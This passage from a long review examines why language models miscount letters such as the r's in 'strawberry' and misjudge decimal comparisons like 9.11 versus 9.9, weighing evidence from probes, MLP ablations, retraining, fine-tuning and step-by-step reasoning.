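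**w***ₖ* · (**h**₀ + *n***c**) = **w***ₖ* · **h**₀ + *n*(**w***ₖ* · **c**).

If **c** is at right angles to **w***ₖ*, the last product is zero, and the count does not affect that digit's score.

Most of the experiments had Qwen3-8B count the animals or objects of one kind mentioned in a passage, though some tested letter counting. Probes recovered the number of items almost perfectly. The average cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens was 0.016, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Random directions would give about the same value.

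The right angle between the probe's direction and the output rows can't fully explain the miscounts, because Garcia found almost the same value, 0.015, on more natural counting questions, and the model got 88.7% of those right. Later layers can turn a count into a form that does affect the output.

Some of the failures may come from how Garcia scored the answers. The main tests forced the model to choose a digit as its next token. On all 600 item-counting questions, an unmodified Qwen3-8B scored a token other than a digit highest, such as a space or a line break. The forced digit may differ from the answer the model would have written a token or two later.

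### Retraining nine rows

Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 of the model's eight billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when only those nine digits are allowed as answers.

| Task | Unmodified | Retrained digit rows | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count items in a passage | 13.7 | 60.7 | 98.7 |
| Count a letter | 49.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
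| Count the entries of a list | 57.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Add two digits | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The retrained rows are less independent of the probe than they look. When the output is limited to nine digits, the model multiplies its final vector by nine rows and picks the digit with the highest score. A linear probe with nine possible answers does the same, and Garcia trained the rows on labelled examples, as one trains a probe. The success of the retrained rows confirms that the final vector contains the count, but it does little to explain why the model gave the wrong count with the original rows.

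For letters, though, this result is stronger than the one from Datta and colleagues, because it concerns the vector from which the model computes its scores, at the position where it answers. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 98.0%, so retraining corrected at least 96% of the model's errors. In those cases, the final vector contained enough information for a trained classifier to find the right number. How far this result generalizes depends on how similar the test questions were to the training questions.

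The improvement was smaller when any token could be chosen as the answer. Letter counting reached 57.7% on this harder test, after training with a method designed for it. Garcia also tested the retrained rows on counting items in free generation, where the model writes its answer token by token, and they scored 0%.

The score of zero is surprising because the unmodified model was right 25.5% of the time in the same test. That model wrote a digit within its first eight tokens on almost every question, while the model with retrained rows never did. Garcia attributes the failure to a format mismatch, in which the model begins with other text and the new rows don't make it write a digit. But the old rows did produce digits under the same conditions, so the retraining must have made digits less likely in free text. This side effect is unrelated to whether the model represents the correct count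 internally.

### Retraining attention instead

In a second repair, Garcia left the output rows unchanged and added small trainable matrices to the query and value weights in every layer, a method known as LoRA. Queries help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Training these 7.67 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model, raised accuracy in free generation to 83.1%.

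That figure is an average for models trained on a mixture of counting items, counting letters and adding digits. When Garcia trained and tested on one task at a time, the repair was least successful on counting letters, the task that resembles the "strawberry" question. The model got only 51.2% right on that task, compared with about 96% on counting items and 100% on addition.

Retraining the output rows wasn't enough when the model generated freely, and Garcia concludes from this that the fault lies partly in how attention carries the count to the position where the model answers. But the retrained model failed in free generation because it stopped writing digits, which doesn't show that attention was at fault.

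A successful repair in the attention weights also doesn't show that the fault is there. Garcia tried the same kind of training on other parts of the model, using one random seed and the item-counting task. Training the MLPs alone gave 96.0% accuracy, while training the queries and values gave 63.5%. Garcia attributes the MLPs' success to a general gain in capacity and still treats attention as the source of the problem, because the right digit ranked 9th in the logit lens after the attention repair and 3,384th after the MLP repair. But a better rank evidently doesn't mean better accuracy, since training only the keys, the part of attention that queries are matched against, brought the digit to rank 1 but accuracy to just 49.5%.

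Training can add a new way of counting in any weights it changes, so to locate an existing fault, researchers need to alter the model without teaching it the task.

### An MLP that writes the wrong number

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, made such a change on a task that involved counting words instead of letters. The models had to count how often "apple" appeared in a prompt that repeated it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Every word was one token, so uneven tokenization can't explain the errors.

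Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace the wrong answers to MLPs near the end of the models. The layer 14 MLP in the 1B model changed the top-ranked number from 12 to 8, and the layer 26 MLP in the 3B model changed it from 10 to 14. Venkatesh concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correct count.

The lens results for the smaller model don't support this description, because the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. Just before the MLP, the leading number was 12 for every list length Venkatesh tested from 8 to 15 words. In the larger model, the leading number was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it was right only for the 10-word list.

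Venkatesh then removed the MLP's contribution by setting its output to zero or, in the larger model, by replacing it with its average output on prompts that list ten different words. The table shows the models' answers.

| Words in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, MLP at zero | 3B, MLP at zero | 3B, MLP at average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
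| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Removing the MLP in the 1B model affected the answer but never produced a correct count. The one answer that had been right, for eight words, became wrong.

The 3B model gives better evidence of a hidden count. When the average replaced the MLP's output, three of the six answers were right and the other three were off by one. The average came from prompts that this model answers with "11", so it might have pushed the answers towards 11. That could explain the result for ten and eleven words, but a constant push towards 11 wouldn't also produce 8, 9, 13 and 14. Some inexact estimate of the number of words must have survived in the model.

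That might be an estimate of the list's length rather than of how often the word appears. Venkatesh trained the probes on 13 prompts, one for each number of repetitions from 3 to 15. Prompts with more repetitions were always longer, so a probe could predict the count perfectly from length alone. The probes succeeded from the first layer after the input, which seems early for a model to have counted a particular word.

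A list with nine apples and one banana separates the list's length from the number of apples, because it has ten words but only nine apples. All five models miscounted the apples when the banana was sixth. Qwen2.5-3B, which counts ten apples correctly, also answered ten for this list, as would be expected if it were reporting the length. Running the existing probes on such lists would show whether they also give ten.

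"Strawberry" has ten letters, so confusing its length with its number of r's would produce a very different error. A probe for the number of r's can't rely on length alone as much, so Datta and colleagues' probes are less likely to have this problem than Venkatesh's.

### The same error with different causes

If a late MLP were the common cause of counting errors, the same repair should work in different models. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by asking seven instruction-tuned models to count the items in 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items.

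The models made different kinds of mistakes on the same lists. Qwen 32B often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. It was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven. Gemma 27B also did worse on odd counts. Llama 70B didn't show this pattern, but 99% of its wrong answers on common words were too low. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item.

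Probes trained on lists of common words recovered the true number of items in 85 to 96% of the cases the models got wrong. When Ait Hou and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes scored about 7%. But a probe trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list and got none of them right. The models' internal vectors may distinguish the lengths a probe has seen without containing a general scale that the probe can extend to longer lists.

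Qwen 32B also showed signs of a late change. In the logit lens, the correct digit was fairly probable in the middle of the network before later layers overrode it. When the list had eleven items and the researchers supplied the first digit, 1, the model gave a probability of 88.5% to 2 as the next digit and only 11.1% to the correct digit, 1.

Ait Hou and colleagues tried to reverse the late change by multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5. If the MLP pushes the model from 11 towards 12, this should push it back half as strongly. In early tests on about eight errors per model, the method corrected six of Qwen's and about 69% of Gemma's. When they tested all the errors at odd lengths and checked the choice of layer on separate cases, it corrected 20% of Qwen 32B's, 25% of Qwen 14B's and 5.5% of Gemma 27B's.

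The fall from 69% to 5.5% is a reason to be cautious about results like the rupee report, in which someone searches for neurons that correct a particular answer and stops once they find them. Some intervention can usually flip a given answer, especially when the model's preference for it is weak.

Even for Qwen, the same change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right, a net loss of 98. It apparently shifted the model's preference between neighbouring numbers without making it better at counting. Steering the residual stream towards the average vector for the right number corrected up to 28% of Gemma's errors, but accuracy on a set of questions Gemma had answered correctly fell from 100% to 35%.

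Transluce's test of the Bible-verse neurons could not have detected a trade-off like this, because the shorter number was the larger one in every pair of decimals it used. Any fix for letter counting should likewise be tested on words that contain the letter once, twice and three times. Otherwise, a change that only makes the model answer "three" more often would appear to fix the "strawberry" error.

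### Does the model know how many r's there are?

The claim that a model knows the right letter count but cannot say it is well supported only if "knows" means that a trained probe can find the count in the model's vectors. Garcia's result for Qwen3-8B is the clearest example, and the gap between probe and answer resembles the one Yuchi and colleagues found in number comparisons. But a probe may itself be computing the count from spelling information stored in the vectors.

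The second half of the phrase, that something keeps a finished count from reaching the answer, has less support. Datta and colleagues inferred suppression from a gap that necessarily grows when the answer is wrong. The tests that removed a late MLP's influence used tasks that involved counting words and list items, not letters. Removing it produced approximate answers in one model, no right answers in another, and more new errors than corrections in a third.

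A better test would change the supposed count inside a model that is processing "strawberry". Levy and Geva did something similar with digits. They altered one digit in a model's internal representation of a number and checked the sum. Researchers could shift the vector at the end of the question from the region the probe reads as two r's to the region it reads as three, and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer changes from two to three, the model uses that information. If the answer stays the same, the probe has found something the model doesn't use for counting.

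Models that answer "one" to almost every question don't make the original mistake of answering "two" for "strawberry". GPT-4o did make it, but outside researchers can't examine its vectors. It would be better to study an open model that counts letters correctly in most words but still answers "two" for "strawberry". Researchers could then compare its vectors for that word with those for "raspberry" or another word whose three r's it counts correctly.

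## Why do reasoning and further training remove the errors, and does that reveal their cause?

In 2026, leading models usually answer both questions correctly, though some chatbots still miscount letters in other words. Most of the evidence for this comes from single tries.

### Do current models still make the mistakes?

The AI company Opper has a web feature that puts one question to several models. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered that 9.11 is not bigger than 9.9. When Opper asked about a less famous pair, 9.9 and 9.12, with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of Fable 5, all four were right. Smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also said that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 in Opper's tests.

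Each model answered each question once, and the larger number was always the shorter one. A model that had only learned to prefer the shorter decimal would have given the same answers. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of leading 2026 models that mixes such pairs with pairs like 9.2 and 9.35, where the longer number is larger. Ni's test of decimal comparison comes closest, but it measured how accuracy changes as numbers get longer.

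Reports conflict on whether recent models can count the r's in "strawberry". Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, write that the most advanced models answered the plain question correctly in November 2025. A month later, Dataconomy reported that ChatGPT still answered two after the release of GPT-5.2. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could now count them, "at long last". TechRadar tried GPT-5.5 the same day, and it counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry", which also has three. Another user's ChatGPT had counted only one in "cranberry". All four models in Opper's later "strawberry" test answered three.

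PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reports that, a month after ChatGPT's announcement, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, miscounted the p's in "Google" as two. *Google’s AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?* (Divya, 2026) lists other miscounts, including one f in "Google" and one o in "Gmail". Google called counting within words a known challenge for language models and said it was working on the problem.

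These mistakes differ from the one with "strawberry" because the words don't contain the letters being counted. Fu and colleagues found that models rarely report absent letters, but their prompt asked for a count of every letter in the word. Unlike that prompt, a question about the p's in "Google" suggests that the word contains some.

There seems to be no systematic test of letter counting in the leading 2026 models. The larger studies from this year cover open models. The small models in Datta and colleagues' study scored close to chance when they had to answer at once. Larni and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, with and without a thinking mode, on counting the letters in a word.

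### Spelling the word out

A model that writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" puts each letter in a separate token, which it can then read like any other text. If it also writes a running count, at each step it only has to recognise one letter and, if that letter is an r, add one to the last number it wrote.

Xu and Ma measured how much this kind of reasoning helps by comparing ordinary and direct answers with four methods. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, and self-consistency, which samples several reasoned answers and takes the most common one. All four methods greatly improved letter counting, and GPT-4o rose from 82.4% with the ordinary prompt to nearly 100%. Self-consistency was the most reliable, but sampling more answers did not clearly improve the results further.

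Xu and Ma conclude that the models already have the knowledge they need and that tokenization is not the real barrier. The first conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4o, since it must have learned how a word is spelled to write out the letters. But the success of reasoning isn't evidence against tokenization as the cause, because spelling a word out replaces its tokens with single letters.

It also gives the model more steps, so the improvement alone doesn't show which of the two changes mattered. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on their shortest strings, putting each letter in quotation marks raised accuracy by about 21 points and counting step by step raised it by about 16, but doing both raised it by about 67. This suggests that hidden letters and too few steps both caused errors on these strings.

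Spelling out a word isn't always enough to correct the count. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but kept giving three as the number of e's, instead of four. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a more powerful model, although it can. The model kept no running count while it spelled the word. It had also answered three before spelling it, and chatbots often stick to an earlier answer, as ChatGPT did in the Mastodon exchange about "strawberry".

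The steps also have to be small enough. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* reports that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, got "strawberry" right but miscounted the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It went word by word, but three of its first ten counts were wrong, and it had skipped six words by then. Each step still required it to give the number of e's in a whole word.

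Larni and colleagues found that thinking mode reduced errors on word length without removing them. With thinking, models scored 100% on English words of one token and 75% on words of six or more, compared with 46.2% on those longer words without thinking. These figures probably overstate the benefit of thinking, because the two groups contain different models. The small Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, ran only without thinking, and larger models did much better on this task. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter version was right 69.8% of the time and the 27-billion version 95.8%.

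Models that ran both with and without thinking give a fairer comparison. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the easier tasks. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes, words that read the same backwards, fell from 95.2% without thinking to 88.6% with it.

Developers can also tell a model to count step by step. In one such instruction, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic told Claude to number each word, letter or character before answering. The instruction was in Claude's system prompt, the text that Anthropic places before a conversation. Such an instruction changes neither the model's weights nor its tokenizer.

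### Writing 9.90 or running a program

For the decimal question, the simplest remedy is to write 9.9 as 9.90, as Claude Fable 5 did in Opper's test. But every explanation of the error is consistent with a right answer for 9.90 and 9.11, so the remedy's success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Other models in Opper's tests compared the tenths digits, 9 and 1. Comparing these digits replaces the wrong procedure with the right one, but it doesn't show why a model would have used the wrong one.

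Java Tech Enthusiast reports that in 2024, asking models to reason step by step could also correct the decimal answer, and that placing the numbers before the question often helped. But Goodside's original question already began with the numbers, and most models got it wrong. The article gives no error rates, so the effect of the order is unclear.

A model that can run programs doesn't have to count or compare anything itself. For "strawberry", it can write the Python command `"strawberry".count("r")`, which returns 3. The model only has to copy the word, and the program reads the individual characters. Xu and Ma found that coding models solved the counting tasks perfectly when asked to write Python, but failed when they answered in ordinary language. The models evidently understood the questions, so misunderstanding them doesn't explain the wrong answers. We can't infer anything more about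 the cause from the program's success, because the program would give the right answer whatever was wrong with the model's own counting.

### Training GPT-4o to count r's

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tests whether further training can remove the error without changing the tokenizer. The researchers chose 7,790 words from a public list of English words, with equal numbers of each length, and asked GPT-4o how many r's each contained. It got 1,188 wrong, or 15.25%. They then fine-tuned it on a different set of words, each labelled with its number of r's, and repeated the test. The fine-tuned model got 57 wrong, or 0.74%.

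They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a's and on m's, and tested each version on all three letters. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on the 7,790 test words.

| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

The researchers suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, and could then add up the r's in a new word made of familiar tokens. For example, if the training words included "blackberry", the model could learn that "berry" has two r's and use this for "cranberry".

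That can't explain why training on r's removed 86% of the errors on m's, because knowing how many r's a word has doesn't help a model count its m's. GPT-4o must already have had information about the m's, which it used better after the training. A greater tendency to answer "zero", which is right for the many words without an m, might also have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. A model that always answered "zero" would get every word with an m wrong, and far more than 1.6% of English words contain one.

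Training on r's or m's hardly changed GPT-4o's error rate for a's, although the model could learn to count a's when trained on them directly. This result is harder to explain, but it makes it less likely that the training only taught the model to answer in the expected form, because that should have helped with a's too.

Xu and Ma had less success with Llama 3. Fine-tuning it on letter-counting answers that included written reasoning raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%, but always answering "one" would have scored at least 78% on the same questions. The training also lowered its accuracy on related tasks, from 74.6% to 64.4% on the length of a word and from 57.8% to 35.0% on the number of different letters. So the training made Llama 3 better at counting a given letter without giving it a general ability to work with letters.

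### Has the model learned to count or memorised the answer?

A model can learn the answer to a viral question without learning to count. Many web pages now explain that "strawberry" has three r's. In Opper's test, Claude Fable 5 wrote that the question had become famous and that models often answered two, so its training data probably included such discussions. But it also spelled the word out, which would have been enough to find the answer.

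TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer for "strawberry", because GPT-5.5 failed on "cranberry". Both words have one r before "berry", so a model that could count the r's in one should manage the other. But in 2024 a Language Log reader found that ChatGPT counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly while still getting "strawberry" wrong. Getting one word right and another wrong is therefore weak evidence of a memorised answer, especially when each word was tried only once.

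A better test would compare "strawberry" with many less famous words of similar length and the same number of repeated letters, asking about each word many times. If a model nearly always got "strawberry" right but often failed on the others, it probably memorised the answer. Misspellings can test this more directly. "Strawbery" has two r's and "strawberrry" has four, so a model that recalls the famous answer should answer three for both. The prompt would need to ask for a count of the letters exactly as typed, because a model might otherwise correct the spelling before counting.

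Rabe and colleagues tried variants of this kind in November 2025. Gemini failed on a version of "strawberry" with an extra r and an added parenthesis. The researchers also show failures on made-up and misspelled words. They selected these examples from attempts to make the models fail, so the examples don't give an error rate. They present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models on the "strawberry" question. A model's answers can make this plausible, but they don't show what was in its training data.

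The decimal question has a similar problem. 16x Eval found that GPT-4o, which had chosen 9.11 in July 2024, later answered correctly. But when 16x Eval asked "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its answer as if the numbers were decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, which is right for versions, but its explanation also confused the version number with a decimal. Perhaps training on the famous question had taught these models to treat such numbers as decimals even when the user says they are versions. To test this, researchers would need to compare models from before and after that training on both decimal and version questions.

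### What the remedies reveal about the cause

The fine-tuned GPT-4o counted letters in ordinary words almost perfectly while still receiving the words as tokens, so tokenization doesn't make the task impossible. But it may have contributed to the original errors, because a model that received separate letters might not have needed the extra training.

In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) doubts the tokenization explanation for another reason. "Strawberry" is a common word, so a model should be familiar with its tokens however they are split. But ordinary text rarely spells words out, so a model can be familiar with a token without knowing its letters.

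Fine-tuning might work by teaching the model spellings, by connecting spellings it has already learned to its answers, or by replacing a tendency to answer "one". The effects of Garcia's retraining of the output rows and Yuchi and colleagues' fine-tuning on number comparisons can also be explained in several ways. A remedy is better evidence about the cause if it supplies only one thing that the model might lack.

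Rabe and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind. They trained small models in pairs, on the same text in the same order and with the same tokenizer. One model in each pair had ordinary token vectors. In the other, they averaged each token's vector with a second vector that encodes its spelling:

*e* = ½(*e*(token) + *e*(spelling)).

The spelling vector is the sum of the vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, each adjusted for its position. Each English letter is one byte.

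In the largest models tested, with about 900 million parameters, adding spelling information to the input raised accuracy on 2,450 letter-counting questions from 12.6% to 27.4%. The ordinary model also said "strawberry" has two r's, while the modified model said three, though this was a single prompt. The larger test is good evidence that missing spelling information caused some of the ordinary model's errors. But the modified model still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, so having the spelling in its input was far from enough.

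Some of the improvement may not depend on correct spellings. In a control experiment, Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another, randomly chosen token. This model still predicted ordinary text slightly better than the unmodified one, with a test loss of 2.901 against 2.912. Correct spellings lowered the loss to 2.897. They don't report how well the model with shuffled spellings counted letters, so it's unclear how much of the 14.8-point gain came from the correct spellings.
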